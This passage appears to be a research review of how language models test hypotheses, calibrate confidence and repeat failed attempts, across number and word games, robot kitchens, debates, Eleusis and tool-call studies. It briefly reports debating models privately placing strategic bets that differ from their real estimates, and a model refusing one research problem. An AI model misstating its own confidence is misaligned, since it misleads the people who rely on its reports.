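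### Why thinking helped without more negative tests

Each Qwen3 model solved more games with thinking on, even though a smaller share of its tests were negative. The improvement came from the later rounds, which added 13 to 26 percentage points to the success rate with thinking on and 5 to 10 with it off. Better first guesses don't explain it, since those of the two larger models were right less often with thinking on. The thinking versions apparently learned more from the answers they received.

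The format of the game helps explain this. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models averaged only seven or eight tokens (short pieces of text, often words) per guess or test, just enough for the single line the instructions required. They had no space to compare a possible rule with dozens of earlier results. With thinking on, they averaged more than 1,000 tokens per guess or test.

The ratio may also be inflated for the models that answered without thinking. It counts any triple that breaks the stated guess as a negative test, even if the model meant the triple to fit and made a mistake. Such mistakes are more likely when a model doesn't write out its working. The ratio also doesn't distinguish well-chosen negative tests from useless ones.

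The software also deleted each round's thinking before the next round began, much as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness does. The thinking models had only a list of guesses and results to work from, so the table may understate what they could do if they kept their reasoning.

### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped human players. The first, Dual-Goal, replaces "yes" with DAX for triples that fit the hidden rule and "no" with MED for the rest, and the player must find the rule for each. A triple that breaks the player's DAX guess is now a positive test of the MED guess, so looking for examples that fit can lead the player to the tests that Wason's players neglected.

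The second, Think-in-Opposites, is an instruction to pick one feature of an earlier triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. For example, after seeing 12, −36, −36, a model may guess that the second and third numbers must be equal, and might then try 2, 4, 6, where they differ. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each model.

| | No added instruction | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
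|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five models without | 19% | 13% | 25% |

The rise from 42% to 56% in the paper's summary applies only to the thinking models. Dual-Goal made the other models do worse on average, perhaps because it requires two rules from models that have no room to work out a single rule.

The two instructions also helped with different rules. For rules about positive and negative numbers, Dual-Goal raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 40% to 93%, while Think-in-Opposites left it at 40%. For rules about odd and even numbers, Dual-Goal lowered it from 87% to 53%. There were only 15 games of each type, but the differences are large enough to suggest that neither instruction helps with every type of rule.

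The researchers also tested whether a model could learn the habit and no longer need the instruction. They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then fine-tuned models to propose the same tests when given the plain instructions. Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64% when trained on its own tests. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35% when trained on its own tests, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 59% when trained on the larger model's.

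They tested whether the training carried over to other tasks by using a game from child psychology in which some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. The player tries combinations of objects to find out which ones switch on the machine and how. They also gave the models competition mathematics problems with up to five retries, telling them after each wrong answer only that it was wrong. Each model in the table had trained on its own records from the number game.

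| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Blickets | 32% → 34% | 57% → 77% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 33% → 60% | 73% → 80% |
| Beyond AIME (mathematics) | 30% → 40% | 52% → 54% |

The larger model clearly improved with blickets and the smaller one with mathematics. The other gains could be due to chance. The larger model had less room to improve in mathematics, but nothing obvious explains why the smaller one gained so little with blickets. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the model doesn't choose any tests there. The final score also includes problems the model solved on its first attempt, so it may have learned to leave a failed approach more readily, or it may have learned to reason better from the start.

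### What more negative testing can explain

Across the models and instructions, higher ratios of negative to positive tests went with more rules found. This could be because stronger models are better both at choosing tests and at working out rules. Failing to find a rule can also lower the ratio. Suppose a model makes two negative and eight positive tests in its first ten rounds, and only positive ones after that. If it finds the rule at the end of round ten, its ratio is 2 to 8. If it doesn't, the remaining 35 rounds count as well and the ratio falls to 2 to 43.

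The added instructions are better evidence, because the researchers changed them while keeping the games the same. Something in the instructions clearly helped the thinking models, but the instructions affected more than the kind of test the models chose. Under Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-8B wrote about 58% more per round, and advice to examine one feature at a time is useful whichever test a player chooses.

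One of Jhaveri and colleagues' checks suggests that the ratio matters less than their main results imply. They gave three thinking models a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed them only four tests. Higher ratios still correlated modestly with success (0.34). But when Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, its success rate stayed at 79%. Qwen3-32B's ratio also doubled, and its success rate rose by only two points. The researchers think this version of the task was too easy for the choice of tests to make much difference. It also removed the need to invent hypotheses, which may be the step the instruction helps with most.

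Another comparison supports the same conclusion. When Qwen3-8B learned from the larger model's ordinary games, without Think-in-Opposites, its success rate rose from 21% to 44%. Its ratio rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, which could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B evidently learned something useful besides making more negative tests. The training records included the larger model's reasoning, so Qwen3-8B may have learned to interpret results as well as to choose tests.

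### A version with words

Bertolazzi and colleagues object that the number-game study did not track whether each guess was too narrow, too broad or partly right. Without that information, we can't tell which kind of test the model needed. Jhaveri and colleagues had already said that their hidden rules are generally broad, but some are narrow, such as "all cube numbers". If the model's guess for that rule is "at least one odd number", the positive test 3, 5, 10 gets a no and refutes the guess.

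The word version largely avoids this problem. The hidden category in each game is animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. The three starting examples all come from a smaller category within it, so the first guess is likely to be too narrow. For example, a player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier when the answer is "animal". The player has 20 rounds, and in each can test three more items or guess the category. Unlike in the number game, a wrong guess gets the reply "incorrect", which refutes it directly but doesn't indicate what to try instead.

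Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano won 12%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66–82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across all twelve models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to win fewer games (a correlation of −0.78).

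The pattern also appears within a single model, so differences in general ability between models can't fully explain it. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. The difficulty of the games may still explain part of this difference. Most models won no more than 30% of the games about artifacts, a category that ranges from guitars to warships, and those games had the highest share of positive tests. A player who can't think of a broader category may not know which items to test outside the current category.

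The researchers designed the games so that negative tests would be more useful. The correlation shows that many models handle this situation badly, but not that they would do better with more negative tests in every game. In a game that began with guesses that were too broad, more negative tests would make them do worse.

Each model also judged its own games, in separate requests that included the answer. A person checked a sample of these judgments and found them mostly 85–95% accurate. Games with a detected mistake succeeded about as often as the others. The check covered only one test and one guess per game, so it could have missed other misleading answers.

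### Failure among partly right guesses

Refuting a hypothesis is only useful if the next one is better. GPT-OSS-120B conclusively refuted its hypothesis in 53% of its tests and GPT-5.2-Chat in 50%, but GPT-5.2-Chat won more games. To see how hypotheses changed between tests, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini label how each stated hypothesis related to the hidden category.

In successful games, most hypotheses were too narrow and grew broader, for example from "bird" to "vertebrate" to "animal". In failed games, more hypotheses were partly right. If the answer is "animal", for instance, "things that live in water" wrongly includes seaweed and excludes dogs. Nearly 40% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in failed games involved a partly right hypothesis, 27 percentage points more than in the games it won. Both positive and negative tests can refute such a hypothesis, so a lack of negative tests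 can't fully explain the failures. A model can drop one wrong hypothesis after another and still not find the right one.

Some of the replacement hypotheses had nothing to do with meaning. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as that they all start with the same letter. These hypotheses may result from failure as much as cause it, since a model that has run out of sensible ideas may turn to spelling, and a longer game gives it more chances to do so. In other failed games, the stronger models considered the right category but moved on or ran out of rounds without guessing it. These failures have more to do with confidence than with the choice of tests, and experiments with the card game Eleusis examine confidence more directly.

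### Newer models choosing experiments

Results from October 2026 show that the strongest models can choose experiments very well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert described each experiment, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. This separated skill in choosing experiments from skill in programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip.

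The main measure compares how much computing two attempts need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed ÷ hours the model needed

If an expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Models are compared with the best of at least two expert attempts at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It attempted seven of the eight problems and refused the other, and removing that problem for everyone barely changed the result. OpenAI's much older o1 had a multiplier of 0.07. Older models like o1 often made little progress beyond their first working solution and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings. This resembles how some models in the number game patched an early guess.

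A model that spent most of its experiments confirming what it already believed could hardly reach a multiplier of 2.3. But the problems also made mistaken beliefs easy to discover, because every solution received a score and a bad idea scored badly whether or not the model doubted it. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Without the scores, both models built their own tests in almost every run. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts never worked without scores.

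The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result could be due to chance. Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores, because parts of the process are random. Suppose the scores typically vary by half a point and a new idea improves the score by 0.3. That result is nearly as likely if the idea does nothing, so its Bayes factor is close to one. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely looked for evidence against its own ideas by repeating an experiment that gave a promising result.

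More thinking time seems to encourage better habits. In one version, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It then often predicted the numerical result in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Both practices make it harder to explain away a bad result. The extra thinking raised its efficiency by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range includes no gain.

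### Newer models searching for evidence

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) places models in unfamiliar simulated kitchens, where each model controls a robot arm on a moving base and has up to 200 decisions to complete a task. Each of the ten tasks depends on something hidden, such as an object in a drawer, a label under a mug or the order in which bolts unlock a box. The model has to discover this and then press a button to submit its work. It gets no score after each attempt. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 23.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 23.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8%.

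Clumsy movement explains only a minority of the failures. When the researchers supplied the hidden information and tested the physical skills separately, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 72–81% of the time. They also traced each failure in the full tasks to the first mistake the model didn't correct, using fixed rules instead of another model's judgment.

| Share of failures | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
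|---|---|---|---|
| Never obtained the evidence | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Had the evidence but decided wrongly | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Failed at a physical action | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Disturbed something and did not repair it | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Missing evidence was the largest cause of failure for all three models. The models had usually seen the relevant drawer or cabinet, often five times or more, but had never opened it. Hiding task objects from view at the start lowered success by 8 to 10 points, and all of the extra failures came from missing evidence.

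Leaving a drawer unopened is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than choosing a positive test in Wason's game. The model may have no belief about what is inside, or it may be giving up because it has few decisions left. Acting on an unchecked belief is more closely related to confirmation bias. In one task, models had to use a balance to find parcels of unusual weight and put them in a box. Of the parcels that the three models wrongly selected, they put 71–84% in the box before the weighings could have shown whether their weight was unusual.

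Opus 5.5 beat the best experts at choosing experiments in the same month that it failed most of these kitchen tasks, often because it lacked evidence. One plausible reason is that almost any experiment in TasteVal returned a useful score, whereas in the kitchen the model had to notice that something was missing and go to find it. But working from camera images and controlling a robot may also have taken up much of the model's effort, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from having to search for evidence.

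The task most like Wason's game involves a box whose lid is locked by a chain of sliding bolts. In some versions the model can see which bolt blocks which. In others a cover hides this, so the model has to try bolts and notice what moves. The success rates below are for chains of the same lengths in both versions.

| Model | Mechanism visible | Mechanism covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 96.4% |
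| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2% | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 34.6% |

The figures come from fewer than 50 attempts per model, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models is too wide to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden order by trial and error, using about 35 more decisions than when it could see the mechanism. Opus 5.5 used about 81 more decisions and usually failed. In 12 of its 26 failed attempts, it pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan, even though it already had evidence against that plan.

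## Whether confidence follows the evidence from round to round

When Claude Opus 5.5 kept pulling a blocked bolt, it already had evidence against its plan. If a model's confidence stays high or rises in such cases, overconfidence might explain why it keeps a wrong hypothesis. To test this, experimenters have to measure confidence after every round, which is harder than measuring it once.

### Ways of measuring confidence

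The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Some experimenters frame the number as an imaginary bet to encourage care. Others infer confidence from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or sample many answers to the same question and count how often they agree.

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Stated number | The model may repeat a customary figure, such as 80%, whatever the evidence |
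| Bet | The number may reflect how the model thinks a player should bet |
| Probability of the answer | The model may be sure of the wording but not of the facts, and many companies don't release the probabilities |
| Agreement between answers | A model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain |

Confidence can also rise just because a conversation gets longer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving older open models clues to a hidden city. In one condition, the latest clue was replaced with an exchange that only confirmed the hint was valid. The study compared several measures of confidence. Two of these were the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct, and when asked whether the clues ruled out every other answer.

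| Model and measure | Before | After an empty exchange | After a real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated number | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, "is it correct?" | 52% | 67% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "are the clues sufficient?" | 14% | 3% | 28% |

The smallest model stated about 88% confidence whatever it received, although only 15% of its guesses were right. Confidence measured with the question about correctness rose after a real clue, but about half of the rise also appeared without one. The question about sufficiency worked best here, though with Qwen2.5 72B the figure fell after a real clue as well as after an empty exchange. All the clues in this experiment were helpful, so it tests whether confidence rises when it should, but not whether it falls when a clue contradicts the model's guess.

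Pooling the rounds of many runs creates a different problem. Failed runs tend to last longer, so a late round is more likely to belong to a failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones 79–86% of the time. A confidence measure that merely fell as a run went on could therefore seem to predict failure. Hathidara recommends comparing attempts at the same task at the same step, which removes the effects of run length and task difficulty.

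### Two debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, an opponent gives the model reasons to doubt its case. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports on 60 debates among ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debate covered one of six policy motions in three rounds: an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After writing each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet. The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the closing speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their final chance of winning at 75% or more.

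Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both assess the same transcript correctly, they can't both put their own chance above 50%. But the debaters had slightly different information, because each bet after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. In a single debate, both might therefore have had some reason to put their own chance above 50%.

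That can't explain the average, however. Sixty debates have 120 debaters and 60 winners, so the bets of well-calibrated debaters would average 50% in every round, whatever each debater knew privately. An average of 83.3% is therefore about 33 percentage points too high. This calculation doesn't depend on who won each debate, so it isn't affected by the AI judges, who disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

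A model's confidence that it will win might still come from an assumption that it is better than its opponent. Prasad and Nguyen removed the basis for that assumption by having each model debate a copy of itself and telling it that its opponent was equally capable.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against other models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
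| Against a copy, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Against a copy, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

The models bet less when they faced a copy of themselves, but their bets still rose. When they were told the correct figure, their opening bets averaged exactly 50%, but the average then rose by 7 points. A model's belief that it is superior therefore explains only part of the overconfidence.

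### Whether the debaters were playing a part

The experimenters assigned each model a side to argue. A model may still be acting as an advocate when it places its bet, so the bet may reflect a debater's confidence rather than the model's best estimate.

Some of the results fit this explanation. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think through why the opponent could win as well as why they themselves would, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. The instruction added no evidence about the debate, so the usual rise must depend partly on how the model approaches its task. In some private notes, models also wrote that they were placing strategic bets that differed from their real estimates. This seems to have been uncommon, since in the debates between different models, only 9.4% of the bets whose notes contained a numerical estimate disagreed with it. But a model playing an advocate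 could keep playing that role in its private notes.

None of the four main versions of the experiment had a neutral copy of each model read the same speeches and estimate each side's chances, so the cause of the excess is still unknown. If the neutral copy's estimates had added up to about 100%, role-playing would explain most of the excess.

Models can also become more overconfident when they aren't defending a side. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and chatbots predicted their scores on several tasks and estimated them again afterwards. People typically lowered their estimates after doing worse than expected. But in a drawing-recognition game with 20 pictures, a version of Gemini predicted about 10 correct answers, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. This result comes from an older model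 and one task at which it was especially bad.

### A card game that penalises wrong guesses

*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) uses a game with a hidden rule, so a model's answer can be checked, unlike in a debate, which has no certain winner. The game is a single-player version of Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. The model holds 12 cards and plays one per round. If the card fits the secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", it joins a line of accepted cards. Otherwise it goes to one side. In every round the model also writes down its tentative rule, rates its confidence in that rule from 0 to 10, and decides whether to make a formal guess. A game lasts at most 30 rounds. Each model plays 78 games, three for each of 26 rules.

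Louapre can therefore check a tentative rule even when the model doesn't formally guess it. Software turns the tentative rule into a program and compares it with the real rule on simulated continuations of the game. The tentative rule counts as correct if it accepts and rejects the same cards as the real rule from then on, even if worded differently.

The first version covered 12 models, and Hugging Face, the AI company where Louapre works, later expanded it to 15. Nearly all were clearly overconfident. When they gave their tentative rule an 80% chance of being right, it was often right only about 20% of the time.

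Some of the wrong rules suggest a reason for overconfidence. In one game, the real rule was that ranks must repeat in pairs, such as two sixes followed by two nines. Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its tentative rule but added conditions about suits, positions and how often each rank could appear. Many other rules fit the same cards, so a model that considers only how well its own rule fits will be too confident in it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked their models whether the clues were sufficient, which depends on whether such alternatives remain.

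### When to guess

The scoring makes it possible to calculate how confident a player should be before guessing:

score = (31 − rounds taken) − 2 × wrong guesses

Suppose a model has probability p of being right. If it is right, guessing now instead of in the next round saves 1 point. If it is wrong, guessing now costs 2 points. The expected gain from guessing now is therefore

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

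This is positive when p is greater than two thirds, so a well-calibrated model should guess once its confidence passes that level. The calculation assumes that if the rule is wrong, waiting one round will reveal it. If the next card is unlikely to do that, waiting is worth less and the model should guess at a lower confidence.

An overconfident model can lose points by following this threshold. A model that is 80% confident expects to gain 0.4 points by guessing, but if it is right only 20% of the time, it loses 1.4 points on average. Most models avoided some of this loss by guessing mainly when they stated 80% or more, and Grok 4.1 waited until it stated 90% or 100%. Because the models were more cautious than their stated confidence required, high confidence alone doesn't show that a model will commit to its hypothesis.

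Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 were the most reckless models and made many wrong guesses. Haiku often guessed when its stated confidence was only 70%, which would have been a good policy if that confidence had been well calibrated. GPT 5.2 Pro was too cautious. It solved 97% of its games and made only 0.13 wrong guesses per game, but after finding the right rule it waited an average of 4.6 rounds before guessing it. This delay lowered its score far more than its wrong guesses did, and it came fifth overall. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a better balance between wrong guesses and delay.

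GPT 5.2 Pro was also the best-calibrated model. When it stated 80% or 90% confidence, its rules were right slightly more often than that. Good calibration evidently doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to stop testing. But the same caution could be an advantage in work where a wrong conclusion is much worse than an extra experiment.

### How long games distort the figures

A game of Eleusis normally ends when the model guesses the rule, so later rounds contain only the harder games. Louapre mentions this when explaining why models write more in later rounds, but it also affects the confidence figures. A game that a model solves quickly contributes only a few confidence ratings, while an unsolved one can contribute up to 30.

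Suppose a model plays ten games. In nine of them, it states the correct rule once with 80% confidence, then guesses it and wins. In the tenth, it states a wrong rule with 80% confidence for 27 rounds. The model finds the correct rule in nine games, but only 9 of its 36 confidence ratings, or 25%, are for a correct rule.

The model in this example is badly overconfident in its last game, but the overall figure makes it look overconfident in nearly every game. Some of the gap between 80% and 20% may have arisen this way, because one persistent error counts many times as overconfidence. The gap alone therefore can't show that overconfidence caused the persistence. Counting each game equally would give a clearer picture, as would tracking confidence in a single wrong rule as contrary cards arrive.

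### Coding and research agents

The models became more confident as the debates went on, but newer models that estimate progress on practical tasks often become less confident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at three points during the work, and another reviewed the finished code.

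| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, and for Opus 4.5 they ended below the true success rate. But the estimates didn't follow the evidence closely. The averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other, so the agents became more doubtful about both. A model can therefore become better calibrated on average without getting better at telling which attempts are failing.

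The estimates were probably higher at the end because the reviewer received the finished code, which looked plausible, without the record of the attempt, which would have shown the difficulties along the way. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. With GPT-5.2-Codex they fell by about the same amount for correct and incorrect code, so the instruction lowered the model's confidence without making it better at recognising failures. With the other two models the estimates fell more for incorrect code, although the difference could be due to chance.

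Agents that search the web show more clearly that models can be highly confident and still change direction often. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models, the largest of them Kimi K2.6, answered difficult research questions and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, they averaged 77% confidence but went on to succeed in only 31% of runs. Yet on one set of questions, the models explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run.

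One agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, as it changed its approach twice, then rose to 95% after it found a promising name. Its confidence therefore fell while the search was going badly and rose when it improved. But it is unclear whether the early numbers described the chance of a correct final answer or only how promising the current search was. Changing search terms also doesn't always mean changing the hypothesis.

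Confidence was a much better indicator of whether the answer was correct by the end of a run. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. The agents were still overconfident, with an average final confidence of 65%. In programming tasks, confidence predicted the outcome earlier in the run. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because code changes constrain what the agent does next, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without losing much.

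### When beliefs move too far

A model can also be overconfident because it puts too much trust in the latest result. One test for this uses the fact that a rational reasoner can't predict which way its own belief will move. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a measurement by fitting a straight line to many belief changes:

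change in belief = constant + slope × belief before

For a rational reasoner, the slope is zero. A positive slope means strong beliefs tend to get stronger, which the paper calls *belief entrenchment*. A negative slope means strong beliefs tend to weaken, a sign of overreaction. Measurement errors can also produce a negative slope. If a model's real confidence stays at 60% but one reading is mistakenly 70%, the next accurate reading will look like a drop.

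In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this error when they tested five models, including GPT-5.4. Each model chose batches of simulated experiments, such as which variants of a protein to test, and received the results before choosing the next batch. The researchers inferred the models' beliefs from both their written reasoning and their choices. The models overreacted to new data, most strongly after the first results, and showed no sign of entrenchment.

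The models changed their beliefs too much, yet their experiments clustered around options already in the transcript, even though the models mentioned exploration in their reasoning in 92% of cases. Someone who saw only those choices might wrongly conclude that the models were clinging to their original beliefs.

According to Akke and colleagues, earlier work found that models became entrenched when they reasoned at length without new data. This may help explain the debate results, since each debater spends much of its time writing arguments for its own side. However, the experiments use different tasks and models, and the debaters also received their opponents' arguments.

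### Cause or accompaniment

In principle, overconfidence can make a model persist with a wrong hypothesis. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a model that started 80% confident in the wrong hypothesis should have switched after two rounds. A model that started 99% confident would need four, even if it followed the rule exactly.

Experiments also show that confidence can influence what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident while it answered multiple-choice questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence most and 7.0% when they raised it most. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but part of the effect may come from directly changing the model's preference for answering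 over declining, because the researchers derived the intervention from cases that differed in the strength of that preference. The experiment also tested single answers, not the revision of a hypothesis over several rounds.

The evidence from repeated feedback is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between confidence in a first answer and later improvement. High confidence didn't stop the web agents from changing direction, and in the earlier experiments with Gemma, disagreement made the model lose too much confidence. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that small models can become more confident when they give in to an objection. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence rose in some conversations after it received a persuasive objection, and in nearly a quarter of those it had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

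Hathidara rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of each run, and its average calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara reports that the training did not reduce task success, but does not claim an increase. This suggests that overconfidence is not the main obstacle to recovery, since correcting it should then have clearly raised task success.

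Overconfidence therefore seems to accompany persistence more often than it causes persistence. It has a clearer effect on when a model stops looking, as in the premature guesses in Eleusis. A direct test would raise or lower a model's confidence in a wrong hypothesis between rounds without changing the evidence, then count how often the model replaced the hypothesis.

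## Why a failed attempt gets repeated

Overconfidence explains little about the crudest form of persistence, in which a model repeats a failed attempt, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the blocked bolt. The model may not take in the feedback, or its own earlier words, still in the transcript, may lead it to repeat the attempt even if it has understood that the attempt failed. A clearer error message should help in the first case but would do little in the second, where changing the transcript would work better.

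### The pull of the old words

In *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), Gumaan tried to measure the two effects separately. The study used a simulated office where a model looks up contacts, writes files and sets reminders through short written commands, or calls. Gumaan added typical mistakes to correct calls, such as a missing argument or a pluralised tool name, so that every model faced the same failed calls. In the main experiment, Gumaan calculated how likely each model was to write the failed call, first with no attempt in the transcript and then with the call and its error message there. The models did not have to write anything for this measurement.

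*Corrective gain* is the fall in the log-probability of repeating the failed action:

corrective gain = log(chance before the attempt) − log(chance after the recorded failure)

A positive gain means that the record makes repetition less likely, as it should. A negative gain means that it makes repetition more likely. To find the cause, Gumaan added a version of the transcript in which a neutral message, "Call recorded.", followed the failed call. This splits the change into two parts:

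effect of the words = log(chance after the neutral message) − log(chance before the attempt)

effect of the failure message = log(chance after the failure message) − log(chance after the neutral message)

The two parts sum to the negative of the corrective gain. Suppose a model should write find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann'), but the transcript contains find_contacts, a tool that doesn't exist. The percentages below are invented to match the proportions in the study, and the logarithms are natural, so the results are in nats.

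| Transcript | Chance of writing the failed call | Log |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 1% | −4.61 |
| Failed call, neutral message | 20% | −1.61 |
| Failed call, error message | 37% | −0.99 |

The words of the failed attempt add 3.00 nats, or 83% of the rise, and the failure message adds the other 0.62, so the corrective gain is −3.62. If the failure message had made a repeat less likely, as it should, the final probability of repeating the attempt would be well below 20%.

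The corrective gain was negative for all six models, and on at least 90% of the items for each. On average, the words accounted for 83% of the effect. Gumaan also compared four possible next calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, where a model always chooses the most likely next piece of text, it would have written the exact failed call on 19% of the items after the attempt and on none before it. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but it gained much less.

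Rewording the error message had almost no effect on repetition, even when the message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the message made repetition more likely, and recording the same failure twice made it even more likely. Both results fit the idea that copies of the old words cause the repetition.

Gumaan concludes that the fault lies in the harness and not in the models' grasp of error messages. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A model that made good use of an error message would become much less likely to repeat the call, but in the office tasks the message made every model slightly more likely to do so. Gumaan also swapped the failure message for one that reported success, and five of the six models were no less likely to repeat the call after the failure message than after the success message. In a second set of tasks,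 which involved repairing Python programs, real error messages made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the reduction was far too small to offset the effect of their earlier words. For these models, both the harness and a poor grasp of error messages seem to be at fault.

### Mistakes the model would have made anyway

All six models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The failed calls are also a limitation, because Gumaan wrote them and the models were unlikely to make most of those mistakes themselves. A stuck agent usually repeats its own mistake, which it was likely to make from the start.

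In October, Gumaan (2026) examined this difference in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, testing eight models, again with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on positions from Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When the experimenter had chosen the mistake, the record clearly made four of the models more likely to repeat it. The results for three others were uncertain, and Llama 3.2 1B became less likely to repeat the move. But when the failed move was among a model's own top three choices, the record usually made the model less likely to repeat it.

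The next table shows how often greedy decoding would produce the failed move given three kinds of transcript. Starting clean means restoring the transcript to how it was before the failed attempt.

| Chance of the move before the attempt | Start clean | Record the move and its failure | Describe the failure without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

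Writing a move into the transcript seems to pull the move's probability towards a middling level, however likely the model was to choose it before. A mistake the model was unlikely to make becomes more likely, while one it strongly preferred becomes less likely but is still often repeated. Any change to the transcript might weaken a strong preference a little, but the written move itself must account for most of the change, because a description of the failure that left out the move preserved much more of the model's original preference.

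The rise from 0.06 to 0.54 in the August figures therefore mostly measures mistakes the model would not have made without the record. This is a danger when a user, another model or a faulty tool has put a bad attempt in the transcript. For an agent stuck on its own mistake, the record probably helps, though not enough. Gumaan has not checked this for tool calls.

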